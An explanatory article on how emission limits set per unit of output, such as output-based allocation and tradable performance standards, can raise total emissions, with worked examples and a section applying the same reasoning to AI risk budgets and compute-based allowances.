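# Risk and emission limits set per unit of output, and how they can raise the total

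## What does it mean to set a limit per unit of output?

A limit per unit of output restricts how much pollution a firm may release for each tonne of steel, megawatt-hour of electricity or litre of fuel it makes, but the firm can make as many units as it chooses. Under a limit on total emissions, once firms have reached the limit, one of them can emit more only if another emits less. Governments have used limits per unit to reduce lead in petrol, to raise the fuel economy of cars and, more recently, to cut carbon dioxide from power stations and factories.

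Total emissions equal emissions per unit multiplied by the number of units. A rule that limits only emissions per unit therefore lets the total rise as firms produce more. The usual way of applying such a rule also gives firms a reason to produce more. Explaining why requires some terms from emissions trading.

### Allowances, trading and the absolute cap

In an emissions trading system, a government limits the emissions of one or more industries and issues allowances up to that limit. An allowance is a permit to emit one unit of pollution, in most systems one tonne of carbon dioxide. Every firm must hand in one allowance for each tonne it has emitted. A firm with spare allowances can sell them or keep them for later years, and a firm without enough can buy more.

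Trading matters because firms differ in what it costs them to clean up. Say the market price is $100 and one firm can avoid a tonne of emissions for $40. It will do so and sell the allowance it no longer needs. A firm that would have to spend $300 to avoid the same tonne buys that allowance instead. The cut happens where it is cheap, and the number of allowances in circulation determines how large the cut is across all firms together. American regulators tried early forms of this on local air pollution in the 1970s, and the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. By 2020 governments had launched or were developing 28 such systems for greenhouse gases, by the count of the World Bank and ICAP in *Emissions Trading in Practice* (2021), a handbook for officials. (ICAP, the International Carbon Action Partnership, is a forum where governments compare notes on emissions trading.)

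A limit on emissions can be absolute or intensity-based. An absolute cap limits total emissions, whatever the level of activity. An intensity-based cap sets only the number of allowances per unit of output or input, so the regulator issues more allowances when production grows and fewer when it shrinks. The World Bank and ICAP point out that even an absolute cap is somewhat flexible in any single year, because firms may use allowances saved from earlier years or credits for cuts made outside the system, and some governments release extra allowances when the allowance price rises too high.

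### Intensity and benchmarks

Intensity is emissions divided by a measure of activity, called the denominator. A cement works that emits 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make 1,000 tonnes of cement has an intensity of 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement.

A benchmark is the intensity at which a regulator hands out free allowances. Regulators differ in how strict they make it. The European Union uses the average of the cleanest tenth of plants for each product, so most plants receive fewer free allowances than they need. New Zealand uses the average of the national sector, and plants cleaner than that average get more than they need.

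How the regulator defines the product can matter as much as the limit itself. Much of the carbon in cement comes from making clinker, an intermediate material. With one benchmark for all cement, a plant that bought its clinker elsewhere would collect allowances for emissions it didn't produce, so the World Bank and ICAP advise regulators to treat production with and without clinker separately. But separate benchmarks can also weaken the incentive to switch to a cleaner fuel. China gives coal-fired and gas-fired power plants different benchmarks, so a coal plant operator who switches to gas may earn nothing from the carbon market for doing so, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The Role of China's ETS in Power Sector Decarbonisation*.

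### Three ways to hand out allowances

A regulator can auction the allowances. Firms then pay for every tonne they emit, and the government collects the revenue.

A regulator can also give each firm a fixed number of free allowances based on its past emissions or output. The simplest version, known as grandparenting, uses past emissions. This favours plants that emitted heavily in the base year, so some regulators instead multiply past output by a benchmark. In both versions, the firm receives the same number of allowances however much it produces this year, provided it stays open. It can sell the allowances it no longer needs if it cuts emissions, but it must buy allowances for all of its extra emissions if it grows.

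Output-based allocation gives each firm free allowances in proportion to what it produces now:

free allowances = current output × benchmark × adjustment factor

The adjustment factor is the percentage of the full free allocation that the regulator grants. New Zealand has used 90 percent for its most emissions-intensive activities and 60 percent for moderately intensive ones. The arithmetic below assumes 100 percent.

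An allocation can be partly fixed and partly output-based. Since 2021 the European Union has started from a plant's historical output but adjusts its allocation when its production, averaged over two years, changes by more than 15 percent. *Allocation* (ICAP, 2023) explains that the allocation method can influence how much firms produce, where new investment goes and how much of the carbon cost firms pass on to customers.

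### One plant under each rule

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of a product a year and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, or 900 tonnes in total. If the benchmark is 0.8, output-based allocation gives the owner 800 free allowances, 100 fewer than the plant needs. If a fixed allocation based on past years would also have been 800, the two rules cost the owner the same for this year's production.

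Now the owner doubles output to 2,000 tonnes with the same equipment. Emissions rise to 1,800 tonnes. Output-based allocation rises too, to 1,600 allowances, and leaves the owner 200 short. The fixed allocation stays at 800, which leaves the owner 1,000 short. At $100 per allowance, this is what the second thousand tonnes of product costs:

| Rule | Allowances to buy at 1,000 tonnes | Allowances to buy at 2,000 tonnes | Carbon cost of the second 1,000 tonnes |
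|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 900 | 1,800 | $90,000 |
| Fixed free amount of 800 | 100 | 1,000 | $90,000 |
| Output-based allocation | 100 | 200 | $10,000 |

The owner's total bill is very different under the auction and the fixed amount, but under both, each extra tonne of product costs the owner $90 in allowances. Under output-based allocation, it costs only $10, because each tonne brings 0.8 free allowances worth $80. Economists call this $80 an implicit output subsidy.

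The reward for cleaner production is the same under all three rules. If the owner of a plant making 1,000 tonnes installs a better furnace and cuts intensity from 0.9 to 0.8, the plant needs 100 fewer allowances, which are worth $10,000. So output-based allocation keeps the incentive to emit less per tonne but removes most of the incentive to make fewer tonnes.

A plant that is already cleaner than the benchmark makes money by growing. If its intensity is 0.7, the second thousand tonnes of output causes 700 tonnes of emissions and earns 800 allowances, so the owner can sell the spare 100 for $10,000. The World Bank and ICAP give a similar example, in which a clean firm gains $20 on each unit it makes, and warn that a benchmark set above a plant's actual emissions can create "perverse incentives to increase output".

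### With and without a cap on the total

Output-based allocation determines how allowances are distributed but does not by itself fix their total number. Regulators have used it with and without an absolute cap.

A tradable performance standard is an intensity limit under which firms that beat the benchmark sell credits to firms that miss it. It has no absolute cap. Carolyn Fischer's *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* (2001) describes an early case, the removal of lead from American petrol. In 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency set an average of 1.10 grams of lead per leaded gallon and let refineries that used less sell credits to refineries that used more. The agency later tightened the average to 0.10 grams. At each step, the total amount of lead depended on how much leaded petrol drivers bought.

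China's national carbon market is a tradable performance standard, as Goulder, Long and colleagues (2024) explain in *China's New Nationwide CO2 Emissions Trading System*. Most Canadian provinces apply a similar method to industry. The Government of Canada's *Industrial carbon pricing in Canada* calls this method output-based pricing.

Suppose ten plants like the one above make up an industry, each with an output of 1,000 tonnes. At a benchmark of 0.8, the regulator issues 8,000 allowances. The plants emit 0.9 on average, so some must cut their emission rates until the industry averages 0.8, and trading determines which ones do. If all ten then double their output, the regulator issues 16,000 allowances, and emissions can double without any firm breaking the rule. The regulator has fixed the average rate, but in Fischer's model the market determines total emissions and the price of a credit.

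Under an absolute cap, the regulator would issue only 8,000 allowances and divide them among firms by their share of the industry's output. If all ten plants double their output, the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 allowances per tonne of product. If only one plant doubles, industry output rises to 11,000 tonnes and the rate falls to about 0.73. That plant then gets about 1,455 allowances and each of the other nine gets about 727, down from 800. The growing plant's owner still gains allowances by producing more, so the subsidy remains, but those allowances come from competitors and total emissions stay the same. The allowance price rises because the industry has to fit more output under the same total.

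This protection depends on the regulator either scaling down the allocation or drawing the extra allowances from a stock it would otherwise have auctioned. The World Bank and ICAP warn that if free allocation is large and output grows too fast for that stock to cover the extra allowances, the system may exceed its cap.

A system's name is a poor guide to whether its limit is absolute or per unit of output. China and the European Union both call theirs an emissions trading system, but only the European one has an absolute cap. The reliable test is whether the number of allowances rises when the whole industry grows.

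### The same question for AI risk

The same question arises for artificial intelligence, with the chance of a catastrophe in place of tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the AI developer OpenAI's definition of severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Risk intensity is expected catastrophic harm, or the probability of catastrophe, per unit of AI activity. No regulator is known to issue permits for it, and one that did so per unit of activity would have to choose the unit. One candidate is compute, the number of calculations used to train or run AI models, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Others are the number of users and the level of capability. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) multiplies a model's training compute by a score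 for its autonomy and a score for its reach, but uses the result to decide how many safeguards the model needs. The closest thing to a full allowance scheme concerns electricity use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would give each company free allowances equal to its FLOP times a benchmark of watts per FLOP. Despite the paper's title, this formula gives a company more allowances the more it computes. The paper's proof that companies would compute less treats each company's allocation as a constant, so it leaves out the subsidy that these extra allowances provide.

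The counterpart of an absolute cap is a risk budget, the total probability of catastrophe that a society decides to tolerate over a period. Most writers on AI have used the phrase more narrowly. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), it is an amount that a single developer may "spend" across the capabilities it builds, and in *CENTRY* (2026), it is divided among the datasets, hardware and models of an AI system. An exception is the forum discussion *Risk contracts*, which suggests a budget of 10^-15 for each human alive in 2016, or a little under one in 100,000 for all of humanity. That total would not grow with the amount of AI. In practice, no AI provider assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* states its risk tolerance as a probability times a severity. Carbon markets offer evidence on how firms behave when allowances grow with output, but we can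 only infer from it how AI developers would behave. Total risk can rise with the number of developers however they behave, because a budget for each developer is itself a limit per unit, with the developer as the unit. If ten developers each impose an independent risk of one in a thousand a year, together they impose about one in a hundred, and a rule written for each developer does not limit how many developers there are.

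## Why does an allowance per unit of output subsidize production?

The plant owner in the earlier example paid $10 in carbon costs for an extra tonne of product under output-based allocation and $90 under an auction. Those figures are for one firm at a fixed allowance price. When every firm in an industry receives output-based allocation, competition pushes down the price of the product, buyers respond, and the allowance price may change too. Fischer worked out these effects in 2001 with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

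### The firm's two decisions

The model has many identical firms, each too small to influence the price of the product or of an allowance. Making one unit costs c(μ), where μ is the firm's intensity. Cleaner production costs more, and each further cut costs more than the last. Under a tradable performance standard with benchmark b and allowance price τ, a firm that sells its product at price P earns

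profit per unit = P − c(μ) − τ(μ − b)

The last term has two parts. The firm pays τμ for the emissions in each unit, just as it would under a tax of τ. It also receives τb for each unit it makes, and this is the subsidy:

implicit output subsidy per unit = allowance price × benchmark

For a given output, each tonne of emissions the firm avoids saves it τ, so it keeps cutting until the last tonne costs τ to avoid. It would stop at the same point under a tax of τ. The benchmark does not affect this choice as long as the firm's own intensity does not affect the benchmark. *Intensity-Based Rebating of Emission Pricing Revenues* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rivers, 2022) states this condition and compares the subsidy with a carbon price whose revenue the government returns in fixed sums. At the same carbon price, intensity is identical under both policies, and output is higher under the subsidy.

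The firm also chooses how much to make. Competition drives the price down to the full cost of one more unit. Under a tax, that cost is c(μ) + τμ. Under the standard, it is c(μ) + τ(μ − b). The industry's average intensity must equal the benchmark, so μ − b is zero for the typical firm and the price is c(b). Buyers pay for the cleaner equipment but not for the harm done by the remaining emissions, so they buy more than they would under the tax.

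### The arithmetic for one product

Suppose buyers take 200 − P units of a product when its price is P dollars. A unit costs 50 + 50(1 − μ)² dollars to make, where μ is the emissions intensity in tonnes per unit, and each tonne does $40 of harm. With no rule, firms have no reason to cut emissions, so the intensity is 1, the price is $50, and the industry sells 150 units and emits 150 tonnes.

Now the government taxes emissions at $40 a tonne. With this cost function, avoiding the last tonne costs 100(1 − μ) dollars, which equals $40 when the intensity μ is 0.6 tonnes per unit. Production then costs $58 a unit and the tax on 0.6 tonnes adds $24, so the price is $82. Buyers take 118 units and emissions fall to 70.8 tonnes.

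A standard of 0.6 tonnes per unit leads to the same intensity and an allowance price of $40. Each firm pays $24 for the emissions from each unit and receives allowances worth $24 for making it. The product's price is $58, buyers take 142 units, and emissions are 85.2 tonnes.

The tax cuts emissions by 79.2 tonnes. Making the original 150 units more cleanly would save 60 tonnes, and making 32 fewer units saves the other 19.2. The standard also saves 60 tonnes through cleaner production, but only 4.8 by reducing output. The difference of 14.4 tonnes is the output rebound, which is the part of the savings from lower intensity that is lost because the rule makes output larger than an equal price on emissions would. Here that is about a quarter of the 60 tonnes saved by cleaner production.

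The 24 extra units cause $576 of harm, and buyers value them at $288 more than they cost to make, so the net loss is $288. Compared with no rule, the tax makes society $1,712 better off and the standard makes it $1,424 better off, which is about five-sixths of the available gain.

A regulator can recover a little of the loss by tightening the standard. Fischer shows that the best standard is usually stricter than the intensity a tax would produce, because a stricter standard also raises production costs and discourages some output. In this example the best standard is about 0.53, which cuts emissions to about 73 tonnes. To find it, the regulator has to predict both how much firms will sell and how cleanly they will produce.

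The allowance subsidizes production compared with a tax, but not compared with having no rule. It cancels the $24 charge for remaining emissions but not the $8 cost of cleaner production, so output is still 8 units lower than with no rule. Emissions rise above the level with no rule only under further conditions.

The size of the rebound depends on how readily buyers cut back when the price rises. If they would buy 150 units at any price, the standard and the tax would produce the same emissions, and the subsidy would only move money from the government to buyers. Fischer expects larger losses in the long run, once buyers have had time to find substitutes. The subsidy also keeps the product cheap, which gives buyers less reason to look for substitutes.

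Böhringer and colleagues simulated the American economy with a carbon price of $28 a tonne, enough to cut national emissions by 20 percent when the government returns the revenue in fixed sums. Under that policy, output in industries such as steel, chemicals and paper fell by about 1.75 percent and their emissions by about 10 percent. When refunds were based on output instead, those industries produced more and emitted more. But most of their emissions cut came from lower emissions per unit of output, so even a subsidy that restored all the lost output would undo only about a sixth of the cut. These results come from a model and apply to a modest carbon price, but they suggest that the subsidy matters most where reducing output would have been an important way to cut emissions.

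### The standard, the refunded tax and the cap

Fischer compares the tradable performance standard with two other ways of returning money to firms in proportion to output.

One policy with the same effect is a refunded tax. Since 1992, Sweden has charged large combustion plants for their nitrogen oxide emissions and returned the revenue in proportion to the energy each plant produces. This design fixes the price of emissions instead of the emissions per unit of output. In the example, a $40 tax collects $3,408, which is refunded across 142 units of output at $24 a unit. Intensity, output and emissions are all the same as under the standard.

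The other is output-based allocation under an absolute cap. Suppose the cap is 70.8 tonnes, the total that the tax achieved. At an allowance price of $40, firms would still make 142 units at an intensity of 0.6, and their emissions would exceed the cap. The allowance price therefore rises to about $48.70, which lowers intensity to about 0.51 and output to about 138 units.

| Rule | What the regulator fixes | Price per tonne emitted | Intensity | Price of product | Output | Emissions |
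|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | $0 | 1.00 | $50 | 150 | 150 |
| Tax, not refunded | Price of emissions | $40 | 0.60 | $82 | 118 | 70.8 |
| Tradable performance standard | Average intensity | $40 | 0.60 | $58 | 142 | 85.2 |
| Tax refunded by output | Price of emissions | $40 | 0.60 | $58 | 142 | 85.2 |
| Output-based allocation under a cap | Total emissions | $48.70 | 0.51 | $61.90 | 138 | 70.8 |

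Under the cap, each unit still brings a firm about $25 in allowances, and output is 20 units higher than under the tax. Emissions are the same under both, but society is about $255 worse off under the cap because firms pay for expensive improvements to their equipment when it would have been cheaper for buyers to use less of the product.

Most real caps cover several industries. Meunier, Montero and Ponssard (2017) note that California and the European Union deduct output-based allowances from a fixed overall total. One industry can exceed its share by buying allowances from others. Suppose the industry in the example receives a fixed pool of 70.8 allowances, which its firms share in proportion to output, and is too small to affect the economy-wide allowance price of $40. It makes about 138 units, emits about 83 tonnes, and buys the missing 12 allowances from other industries. Total emissions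 stay the same because those industries emit 12 tonnes less.

If those industries receive output-based allowances too, the common allowance price rises. Fischer considers an extreme case with two industries. In one, customers buy the same amount at any price. That industry cuts emissions more than would be ideal and sells its spare allowances to the other, where the subsidy has increased sales. She calls the result "false gains from trade" because the firms profit from correcting a cost difference that the subsidies created.

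The designs also respond differently when low-emission firms join the scheme to collect the subsidy. Suppose 40 percent of the counted output comes to be made by new entrants that emit nothing and whose products don't compete with the original one. Under a standard of 0.6, the original firms can return to an intensity of 1, because the average across all firms is still 0.6. Allowances become worthless and emissions return to 150 tonnes. Under the refunded tax, the original firms still pay $40 a tonne but share the refund with the newcomers, so their subsidy falls from $24 to $14.40 and their emissions fall to about 79 tonnes. Under the cap, emissions stay at 70.8 tonnes however many firms join. So the standard works as well as the refunded tax in a closed industry, but is much more vulnerable to a loose definition of which firms and products count.

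A refunded tax gives large firms less reason to cut intensity. A firm with half the industry's output gets back half of any extra tax it pays, so a $40 tax gives it the same reason to cut intensity as a $20 tax would. In the example, it would stop at an intensity of 0.8. Fischer (2003) points out in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* that a monopolist would have no reason to cut at all. A fixed standard avoids this problem as long as no firm is large enough to influence the allowance price. Under a cap, a large firm that expands reduces the number of allowances per unit for everyone, including itself. It therefore gets a smaller subsidy for growing than a fixed rebate would give it, according to *Output-Based Allocation of Environmental Policy Revenues and Imperfect Competition*.

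### When efficiency makes a product cheaper to use

Output can also grow because a more efficient product costs less to use, a pattern economists call the rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that better steam engines had made coal more attractive to industry and that Britain was burning more of it. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if cheaper cooling leads the owner to run it more and use 1 extra, the rebound is 10 percent. For total use to rise, as Jevons described, the rebound must exceed 100 percent. Gillingham and colleagues find little support for rebounds that large, although they consider the effects on the whole economy poorly understood.

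This efficiency rebound happens, with or without allowances, when using less of an input such as fuel saves the user money. The output subsidy exists even when cleaner production costs more, as in the example above. A scheme can produce both effects. If a regulator gave AI companies allowances for each calculation, as Bornstein and Bedi propose, a more efficient chip would lower a company's electricity bill per calculation, and the company would also receive allowances for each one.

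A rule that forces firms to become more efficient can have a smaller efficiency rebound than a free improvement in technology, or none. In *Costs of energy efficiency mandates can reverse the sign of rebound*, Fullerton and Ta (2020) use plausible numbers to calculate a rebound of 12 percent for a free improvement and zero or slightly less for a stricter efficiency standard. The standard makes appliances and cars more expensive, which leaves households with less to spend on everything, including energy. Fullerton and Ta cite engineering estimates that, for a midsize car, one more mile per gallon costs $68 to achieve at 36.5 miles per gallon and $153 at 52.1. A 2018 US government analysis of fuel-economy rules assumed a rebound of 20 percent, which they consider far too high because it leaves out these costs.

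They also describe what happens when a costless invention arrives while a binding standard is already in force. Buyers don't become more efficient, because they already had more efficiency than they wanted to pay for. They only save money and spend some of it on things that use energy. Similarly, suppose an invention halves the extra cost of clean production in the one-product example. Under the fixed standard of 0.6, firms stay at 0.6, the product becomes $4 cheaper, and emissions rise from 85.2 to 87.6 tonnes. Under the $40 tax, firms use the invention to cut intensity to 0.2, and emissions fall from 70.8 to 25.2 tonnes. To get a similar benefit from a standard, the regulator has to notice the invention and tighten the rule.

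### How strongly does the use of computing respond to price?

The size of an efficiency rebound depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If electricity were the whole cost of a calculation, halving the electricity per calculation would reduce total electricity use by about 29 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, leave it unchanged at 1, and increase it by about 15 percent at 1.2. Chips and buildings also cost money, so saving electricity alone lowers the price by less and increases use by less.

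Estimated elasticities for computing fall both above and below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects several estimates for cloud computing, where customers rent processing power over the internet. One study found an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. Later work found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and another study found about 0.5. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report preliminary short-run elasticities just above 1 for the use of AI language models, from which they infer limited scope for a Jevons effect. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), describes demand as inelastic overall. It also reports that some very cheap and fast models attracted so many new tasks that total token use rose.

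Neither of these AI studies settles what would happen over many years. Short-run estimates miss the products that companies build only after computing has become cheap. On the other hand, some of the extra use of a cheap model comes from customers switching from its rivals, which doesn't increase total use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts a large rebound, arguing that AI systems that reason at length have no natural point at which more computing stops being useful. That argument is about future demand, and the elasticities measured so far are too close to 1 to confirm it.

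### Growth that would have come anyway

Production also grows because populations and incomes rise or people find new uses for a product. A limit per unit of output permits this growth without causing it. The causes are hard to separate in the figures on data centres. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that their workload grew by 340 percent while their energy use rose by 20 to 70 percent. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by about 60 to 73 percent. Some of the new work was done because computing had become cheaper, and some would have been done at the old price, but the totals don't show how much of each.

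In the one-product example, suppose demand grows so that buyers want 40 more units at every price. Under the standard of 0.6, output rises from 142 to 182 units and emissions rise from 85.2 to 109.2 tonnes. Emissions also rise under the $40 tax, from 70.8 to 94.8 tonnes. Only the cap keeps emissions at 70.8 tonnes, which requires the allowance price to rise to about $59.

The standard reduced output by 8 units, since output reached 182 after the growth and would have reached 190 with no rule. The increase of 32 units from the 150 produced before the standard is therefore not a measure of the standard's effect. Under a $40 tax, output would have been 158, so the subsidy in the standard increased it by 24. Measuring the subsidy in a real industry means estimating what firms would have produced if they had faced the same price on emissions without being paid to produce more.

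## When can the total rise although the rate per unit falls?

When emissions per unit fall by 10 percent, total emissions rise only if output grows by more than 11 percent. In the one-product example, output shrank slightly because cleaner production made each unit more expensive.

Total emissions from any single product also fall if a lower rate makes each unit more expensive and buyers respond by buying less. They fall below the level with no rule, but by less than they would under an equal price on emissions.

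A limit per unit of output can fail to reduce total pollution when whatever a firm buys to cut pollution also helps it produce more. Helfand (1988), in *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, modelled a firm with two inputs that both increase output, one of which adds to pollution while the other reduces it. To meet the limit, the firm normally uses less of the polluting input and more of the other, so its output may go up or down. Helfand also mentions that officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency feared factories would meet limits on water pollution per unit of water used by using more water, without cleaning anything up.

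### When some products are cleaner than others

Most standards cover several products with different intensities. California's low carbon fuel standard, which the state's governor ordered in 2007, limits the average emissions of all the fuel that a company sells. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009), in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, worked out what such a rule does to each fuel:

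charge per unit = allowance price × (intensity of the product − standard)

The standard works like a tax on products that emit more per unit than it allows and a subsidy for those that emit less, even though the cleaner products still pollute. Firms can lower average emissions per unit by making less of the dirty product or more of the clean one, and doing both is profitable. Total emissions rise if the extra clean output adds more than the cut in dirty output removes.

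Suppose an industry sells 100 units of a dirty product that emits 1 tonne per unit and 50 units of a cleaner product that emits half a tonne per unit. Total emissions are 125 tonnes, and the average intensity is 0.833 tonnes per unit. The two products have separate customers. A charge of $10 per unit would cut sales of the dirty product by 10 units, and a subsidy of $10 per unit would increase sales of the cleaner product by 100 units. Smaller charges and subsidies would have proportionally smaller effects.

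The regulator now sets a standard of 0.80. The allowance price settles at $5.32, which adds a charge of $1.06 to each dirty unit and gives a subsidy of $1.60 to each clean one. Dirty output falls by about 1 unit and clean output rises by about 16. The average intensity is 0.80, as the rule requires, and emissions are 131.9 tonnes.

| Rule | Which product responds more | Dirty units | Clean units | Intensity | Emissions |
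|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 100 | 50 | 0.833 | 125 |
| Standard of 0.80 | Clean | 98.9 | 66.0 | 0.80 | 131.9 |
| Standard of 0.70 | Clean | 87.8 | 131.6 | 0.70 | 153.6 |
| Standard of 0.55 | Clean | 15.9 | 143.4 | 0.55 | 87.6 |
| Standard of 0.80 | Dirty | 79.6 | 53.1 | 0.80 | 106.1 |

The last row swaps the two responses, so sales of the dirty product change more easily than sales of the clean one. The same standard now cuts emissions by 15 percent. At a standard of 0.80, total emissions rise only if the clean product's response is more than a third larger than the dirty product's. In the first case, the clean product's response is ten times as large.

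Tightening the standard from 0.80 to 0.70 raises total emissions further, because firms comply mainly by selling more of the clean product. Emissions fall below the original 125 tonnes only when the standard is below about 0.58. If the clean product emitted nothing, selling more of it would not raise the total.

An emissions tax of $5.32 a tonne would make both products more expensive. Sales of the clean product, which respond strongly to price, would fall to about 23 units and sales of the dirty one to about 95. Emissions would fall to 106 tonnes, but the average intensity would rise to 0.90. The industry would therefore fail the standard despite cutting its emissions by 15 percent, even though it could pass after increasing them. Holland and colleagues point out that in their model, too, the best mix of fuels for society may violate the standard.

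### Two proofs and a simulation

Their Proposition 2 states that a low carbon fuel standard may raise or lower emissions. They prove it twice, each time with a small numerical example. In both, the two fuels are perfect substitutes, and the dirty one emits 1 unit of carbon per unit of energy while the clean one emits 0.75.

One proof depends on how steeply the cost of dirty fuel rises with output. Suppose each further unit costs $2 more to make than the one before. A producer facing a charge then needs to cut output only a little before the remaining units are cheap enough to be worth making. Under a standard of 0.875, dirty output falls from 24.2 to 18.8 units, clean output rises from 8.4 to 18.8, and emissions increase from 30.5 to 32.8. If each further unit costs only 50 cents more than the last, the same standard cuts dirty output from 90.4 to 35.3 units and emissions by about a third.

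The other proof gives both fuels equally steep cost curves and varies the standard. With no rule, emissions are 52.7. A standard of 0.9 raises them to 53.7, and a stricter one of 0.875 cuts them to 47.7. The 0.9 standard is closer to the dirty fuel's intensity than to the clean fuel's, so the subsidy on a clean unit is one and a half times the charge on a dirty unit. At 0.875, halfway between the two intensities, the subsidy and the charge are equal. Holland and colleagues also use this example to show that having no standard may be best. If a unit of carbon does $20 of harm, every standard strict enough to change what firms do leaves society worse off than no standard.

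Both examples assume that buyers respond very strongly to price. In the case with steep costs, the price of fuel drops by half a percent and people buy 15 percent more. Real drivers respond far less. For the United States, Holland and colleagues assumed that a 1 percent price cut would increase fuel use by between 0.1 and 0.5 percent.

With those more realistic figures, they simulated a national standard for gasoline and ethanol, starting from the 2005 market. They cut the average intensity by 1, 5 and 10 percent under each of seven sets of assumptions about supply, demand and the carbon content of ethanol. Emissions rose in only one of the 21 cases, by 0.1 percent. In that case, ethanol producers could expand easily, gasoline producers responded weakly, and the standard cut intensity by just 1 percent. The price of fuel fell from $2.27 to $2.18 a gallon, and drivers used about 1.1 percent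 more. Under the same assumptions, the 10 percent standard cut emissions by 12 percent.

Across all seven sets, cutting intensity by 10 percent reduced emissions by 11 to 45 percent. The total fell by more than the rate because fuel became more expensive and drivers bought less. Holland and colleagues conclude that a rise in emissions was unlikely in practice. They object more strongly to the cost, which was at least twice that of an efficient policy that cut emissions equally.

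A difference in intensity alone isn't enough to raise the total. The clean product must itself pollute substantially, and most of its extra sales must be new sales rather than replacements for the dirty product. Ethanol meets only the first condition. It emitted about three quarters as much as gasoline in most of the simulations, but drivers buy it instead of gasoline.

Other economists had noticed this possibility earlier. In *The Limits of Market-Oriented Regulatory Techniques* (1983), John Kwoka studied a monopolist carmaker under the American fuel-economy standard, which limits the average fuel use of the cars a company sells. He showed that total car sales can rise, which can cancel some or all of the fuel savings. In *Standards versus Standards* (1991), Helfand compared several kinds of pollution limit and warned that a limit per unit of output "could lead to the perverse result that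 pollution increases". Holland and colleagues extended the argument to competitive markets and to supply and demand curves of any shape.

### Exam results and other rates

Holland and colleagues say their results apply to any policy that regulates a rate when its target is a level. Their non-environmental example is No Child Left Behind, an American law that required a certain percentage of a school's pupils to pass standardized tests. A weak pupil who takes the test lowers the pass rate, so the rule works like a tax on entering weak pupils and a subsidy for entering strong ones.

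Suppose 70 of a school's 100 pupils would pass a test. The school finds reasons to excuse 20 of the weakest from the test, 5 of whom would have passed. Its pass rate rises from 70 to 81 percent, but the number of passes falls from 70 to 65. The fuel companies improved their rate by expanding the denominator, whereas the school does so by testing fewer pupils.

Holland and colleagues cite two studies of this pattern in schools. In South Africa, the pass rate in the school-leaving exam rose after 1997 while the total number of passes fell slightly. The researchers attributed this partly to how schools responded to political pressure over their pass rates. In Florida, after the state introduced a new test in 1996, schools more often reclassified low-performing pupils as disabled, which exempted them from the test. Holland and colleagues add that primary and middle schools may have little control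 over who sits a test. A firm that can choose what to sell and to whom usually has much more control over its denominator.

### When activity grows faster than the benchmark tightens

Emissions can also rise because demand is growing. If an industry just meets its benchmark every year, then

emissions this year ÷ emissions last year = (1 + growth) × (1 − tightening)

where growth is the proportional increase in output and tightening is the proportional cut in the benchmark. With growth of 5 percent and tightening of 3 percent, the result is 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185, so emissions rise by 1.85 percent a year. After ten years of this, intensity is 26 percent lower and emissions are 20 percent higher.

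When output grows by a fraction g, the regulator has to cut the benchmark by g ÷ (1 + g) to keep the total constant. That is 4.8 percent when output grows by 5 percent, and 50 percent when output doubles. The data centres in the previous section increased their workload by 340 percent, so energy per unit of work would have had to fall by 77 percent to keep their total energy use constant. It fell by about 60 to 73 percent, so their total energy use rose.

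As explained in the previous section, a rise of this kind does not show that the rule caused it, even if emissions end up higher than they were before the rule. If buyers in the one-product example came to want 120 more units at every price, emissions would rise from 150 tonnes before the rule to 157 under the standard, but without the rule they would have reached 270.

Someone who compares total emissions before and after the rule would conclude that it had failed, even though it would look completely successful to someone who considers only emissions per unit. If the aim is to stay within a fixed total, however, whether the industry has exceeded that total does not depend on why emissions grew.

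### When a capped system trades with an uncapped one

An absolute cap limits total emissions only if firms can't bring in allowances from a system without one. Fischer (2003), in *Combining Rate-Based and Cap-and-Trade Emissions Policies*, found that if firms under a cap can trade allowances with firms under a tradable performance standard, and the two groups make unrelated products, their combined emissions rise whichever group buys the allowances.

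On its own, the one-product industry has a benchmark of 0.6, an allowance price of $40 and an output of 142 units, for which it receives 85.2 allowances. If its firms can trade with a much larger capped system where allowances cost $60, they cut their intensity to 0.4 and sell the allowances they no longer need. Production costs rise to $68 a unit, but each unit brings in $12 from allowance sales, which competition forces firms to pass on to buyers. The product's price falls from $58 to $56 and output rises to 144 units. With the benchmark still at 0.6, the industry receives 86.4 allowances, 1.2 more than before.

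If allowances cost only $20 in the capped system, the industry buys them instead. Its intensity rises to 0.8, production costs fall to $52 per unit, and it spends $4 per unit on extra allowances. The product again costs $56, so output is 144 units and the regulator issues 1.2 more allowances, as before. Trade in either direction lowers the product's cost, which raises output, and the regulator issues more allowances as output rises. The number of allowances in the capped system stays the same, so combined emissions rise by 1.2 tonnes.

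The increase of 1.2 tonnes is small next to the 28.8 allowances traded. Buyers of the product gain $286, while the extra emissions, at $40 a tonne, do $48 of harm, so trade is worthwhile overall in this example. Boom and Dijkstra (2006), in *Permit Trading and Credit Trading*, likewise find that combining the two kinds of scheme may increase welfare. With allowances at $60, tightening the benchmark slightly, from 0.6 to about 0.593, would prevent the increase in combined emissions and still leave the product cheaper than without trade.

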